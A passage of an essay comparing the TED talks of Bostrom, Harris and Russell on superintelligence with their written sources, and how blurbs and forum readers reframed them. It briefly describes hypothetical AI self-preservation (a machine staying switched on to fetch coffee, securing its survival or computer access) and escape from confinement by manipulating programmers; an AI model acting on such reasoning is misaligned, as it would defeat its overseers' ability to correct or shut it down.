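- The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance faster.
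- Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI might run into a wall as problems become exponentially harder. He thought such a wall might also explain why whales and elephants, with brains bigger than ours, aren't superintelligent.

Bengio has since signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the doubters of 2015 weren't necessarily right. But the audience could have learned from one sentence about them that the speed of AI progress was in dispute.

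Bostrom's talk contains fewer qualifications than his Edge essay, more likely because he was speaking to a live audience than because he lacked time. The essay has about 500 words, roughly a fifth as many as the talk, yet Bostrom used it to say that people should spread their estimates over a wide range of dates, and that "human-level" may not be a very meaningful idea for some kinds of AI. He even allowed that things might work out "without any special effort on our part". Listeners can't go back over a difficult clause, and they can follow an image such as a train much more easily than a probability distribution.

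Harris carried much of his essay into the talk almost word for word, including the perfect labour-saving device, the people left "free to starve" and the rumours that make our species "go berserk". The essay is about half as long as the talk, so he had room to add material, including a list of three assumptions that he challenged the audience to find fault with. The list makes the talk's premises clearer than the essay's, which is the opposite of what TED's critics would predict.

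Harris also dropped an argument that the talk badly needed. In the essay he wrote that a true AGI would probably acquire new values or develop dangerous near-term goals, and he asked what it might do to secure its own survival or its access to computers. This brief version of the argument about instrumental goals would have given the audience at least some reason to expect the machine's goals to diverge from ours. On stage he used the ants instead, which illustrate what happens after the goals have diverged. He also cut a question about whose values should count, and a picture of ten young men "drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to flip a switch".

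Harris distorted his argument in the last line of the talk. He ends the essay by saying that we "seem" to be building a God and should wonder "whether it will (or even can) be a good one". In the talk, he says we "have to admit" that we are building some sort of god and should "make sure it's a god we can live with". Harris made the prediction firmer and turned an open question into an instruction. The essay's ending is more honest, because nobody can make sure of something that may be impossible.

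Russell had the hardest text to adapt. In just over a minute and without an equation, he explained the off-switch paper's main idea, that a robot uncertain about people's wishes has a reason to accept shutdown. He left out the paper's warning about too much uncertainty.

Russell then told the audience, "You are provably better off with a machine that's designed in this way." The proof's most important condition is that the person is rational and knows what she wants, which Russell didn't mention in the talk itself. It came up only in less than two minutes of questions afterwards. Anderson asked about a hardwired off switch, and Russell explained that the more rational the person is, the more willing the robot should be to accept shutdown. The recordings of Bostrom's and Harris's talks end with applause, so nobody got to ask Harris why the machine's goals would differ from ours.

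Tegmark also sharpened his source when he stated three of the Asilomar principles more strongly than the people who drew them up.

### What the LessWrong readers missed

Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people already worried about superintelligence, discussed Bostrom's talk soon after its release. One reader liked it but wrote in *Bostrom should modify his standard reply* that it was "less polished than TED talks often are". The reader also worried that Bostrom might look like an ivory-tower philosopher because he gave no impression that anybody was already working on the problem.

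Bostrom's institute described the talk differently, reporting in a notice that he had discussed its research on AI safety. But he touched on that research only in an opening remark about colleagues who "sit around and think" about machine intelligence, and in a passing mention of decision theory and logical uncertainty near the end. The reader was right, and Bostrom could easily have said more about the field. In his Edge essay he had mentioned a "tiny but burgeoning field", the kinds of talent it needed and a large meeting to plan its research. Those facts would have been more useful than the bonobo example to a mathematician who found the talk convincing.

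Another reader was concerned that Bostrom had implicitly treated superintelligence as inevitable, which might push an audience out of "reality-mode" and into "fantasy-mode". This is only partly fair, because Bostrom said that scientists "may" learn to build such machines and that "we might then see" an intelligence explosion. But once he had introduced the superintelligence, he spoke as if it would eventually escape.

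A first-time commenter on the forum wanted an extra argument about confinement. Even if some developers kept their AI in a perfect box, somebody else could build a dangerous system and release it, on purpose or through carelessness. So people would need to know how to make a safe superintelligence even if boxes worked. This is a good point, and it would have fitted into two sentences. It also doesn't depend on the radio waves and manipulated programmers that made Bostrom's version sound like a thriller.

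Others praised the talk, one of them for making the case "without seeming threatening". Most of these readers already knew the subject, so they could tell what was missing but were poor judges of how the talk would strike a newcomer, as one of them admitted.

### The lines that travelled

Bostrom was describing a benefit when he called machine intelligence "the last invention that humanity will ever need to make", and he went straight on to cures for ageing and the colonisation of space. TED's blurb for the talk puts the same line directly after a warning that AI "will overtake us", and his TED profile calls Good's version an "ominous idea". The line can be read as a promise or a threat because it leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile. We won't need to invent anything else if the machine invents things for us, but if it doesn't, we will still need to and may not get the chance.

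How much of Bostrom's argument reached readers depended on who passed it on. In March 2016 a dental trade publisher reprinted TED's blurb with a link, under the title *What Happens When Our Computers are Smarter Than We Are* (Aegis Dental Network, 2016). Readers who didn't follow the link saw only four sentences, which reduced a survey of experts' opinions to "research suggests". CSER, the research centre in Cambridge, instead quoted the passage about the mouse, the chimpanzee and the village idiot, which includes reasoning that a reader can disagree with.

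Harris's line about a god also spread, and Davey repeated it in his summary for the Future of Life Institute. The same month, Maciej Cegłowski mocked belief in superintelligence as a religion. Harris's line helped skeptics make that comparison, although he had become famous by attacking religion.

Russell chose his own slogan, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He introduced it as the talk's "high-value takeaway", a word Morozov had used as an insult, and told people to repeat it three times a day. It is a much better slogan than the other two because anyone who remembers it can work out that a machine with almost any task has a reason to stay switched on. Listeners can't reconstruct an argument from "a god we can live with" because the line contains no reasoning.

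Even so, Russell's line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" covers only the problem. Someone who remembers nothing else from the talk won't know why uncertainty about people's wishes might help, which was Russell's original contribution. The line can still lead them to that idea, because it became the title of a later article that explains his three principles.

The worst slogans are in the blurbs, which TED's staff presumably wrote. The one for Harris begins, "Scared of superintelligent AI? You should be". But Harris opened by saying that most people in the room would not be scared and would find the idea "kind of cool". He was trying to explain why people feel too little fear, while the blurb addresses readers who already feel it. The rest of the blurb is fairer, since it includes his ant analogy and says only that machines "may" treat us as we treat ants. Payne (2016), in *Sam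 Harris*, a post on the robotics site Robohub, reprinted the blurb and added a much calmer verdict: "A thoughtful, long-term view."

On Russell's page, TED promised a talk about preventing "the catastrophe of robotic takeover" as we move towards "all-knowing machines". He used neither phrase on stage. Russell's own centre at Berkeley posted a milder description, *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2017), in which the aim is to ensure that such systems "are not used in ways we'd regret". This also misstates his argument, because it suggests that the danger lies in misuse. His example of the coffee robot involves no misuse, since the owner only wanted coffee.

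### Did the speakers know?

Two months before his TED talk, Bostrom complained in his Edge essay of a tendency "to assimilate any complex new idea to a familiar cliché". On stage he teased newspapers for using the same picture with every article about the future of AI, and asked the audience not to think in "vivid Hollywood scenarios". Half a minute later he described a machine that sticks electrodes into people's faces. He called this a cartoon example, but people remember a vivid image more easily than the caveat attached to it. Careful wording wouldn't have completely protected his argument from simplification, as Booch's account of machines with a thirst for information shows.

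Harris told his audience that enjoying these ideas "is part of the problem". That is close to Heller's complaint about TED, and Harris applied it to his own talk. He still made the talk very enjoyable, with jokes about Justin Bieber and Burning Man. The transcripts record laughter three times for Bostrom, seven times for Harris and fourteen times for Russell. Russell's talk was also the one that included a theorem, so making people laugh evidently doesn't prevent a speaker from telling them something difficult. Harris wanted his audience to act on a danger, which may be harder to get people to do after making them laugh.

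The TED format also isn't to blame for every distortion. Bostrom's book is long and full of caveats, but Brundage complained in 2015 that newspapers and websites kept misrepresenting it and the people who recommended it. Writers claimed to refute Musk and Gates by pointing out how limited current AI was, but they missed the book's argument for starting safety research early even if superintelligent machines are decades away. Both articles Brundage cites appeared before Bostrom's TED talk.

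Some of the gaps were in the arguments from the start, so a speaker with more time would have faced them too. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, supported work on AI safety. But he said in an interview posted by the institute that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the money and careers that people had committed because of them.

### An invitation to the longer work

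TED's defenders say that people shouldn't judge a talk as if it were a book. In Hacker News' *We Need to Talk About TED* (2013), a discussion of Bratton's speech, the organiser of a large European TEDx event compared a talk to the blurb on a book's back cover, which is meant to interest people enough that they find out more. At least one admirer used Bostrom's talk this way. Singularity Weblog recommended it together with *Superintelligence* in place of an interview that Bostrom had cancelled.

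This is a good defence of leaving things out. Nobody expects a back cover to include the fraction from Bostrom's book, and a viewer who goes on to read the book will find it there. But the defence doesn't justify changing the claims. A viewer who has heard that a theorem makes her "provably better off" has no particular reason to look for the assumptions, because she thinks she knows the result. Russell could have fixed this by adding a condition such as "if you know what you want".

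More time would help some speakers. Eliezer Yudkowsky had six minutes and no slides for his 2023 TED talk, and he said this left no room for his reasons, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. TED has since become more flexible about length. Its playlist on artificial intelligence includes a 47-minute conversation with Sam Altman from 2025 and *The AI revolution is underhyped*, a conversation of more than 25 minutes with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.
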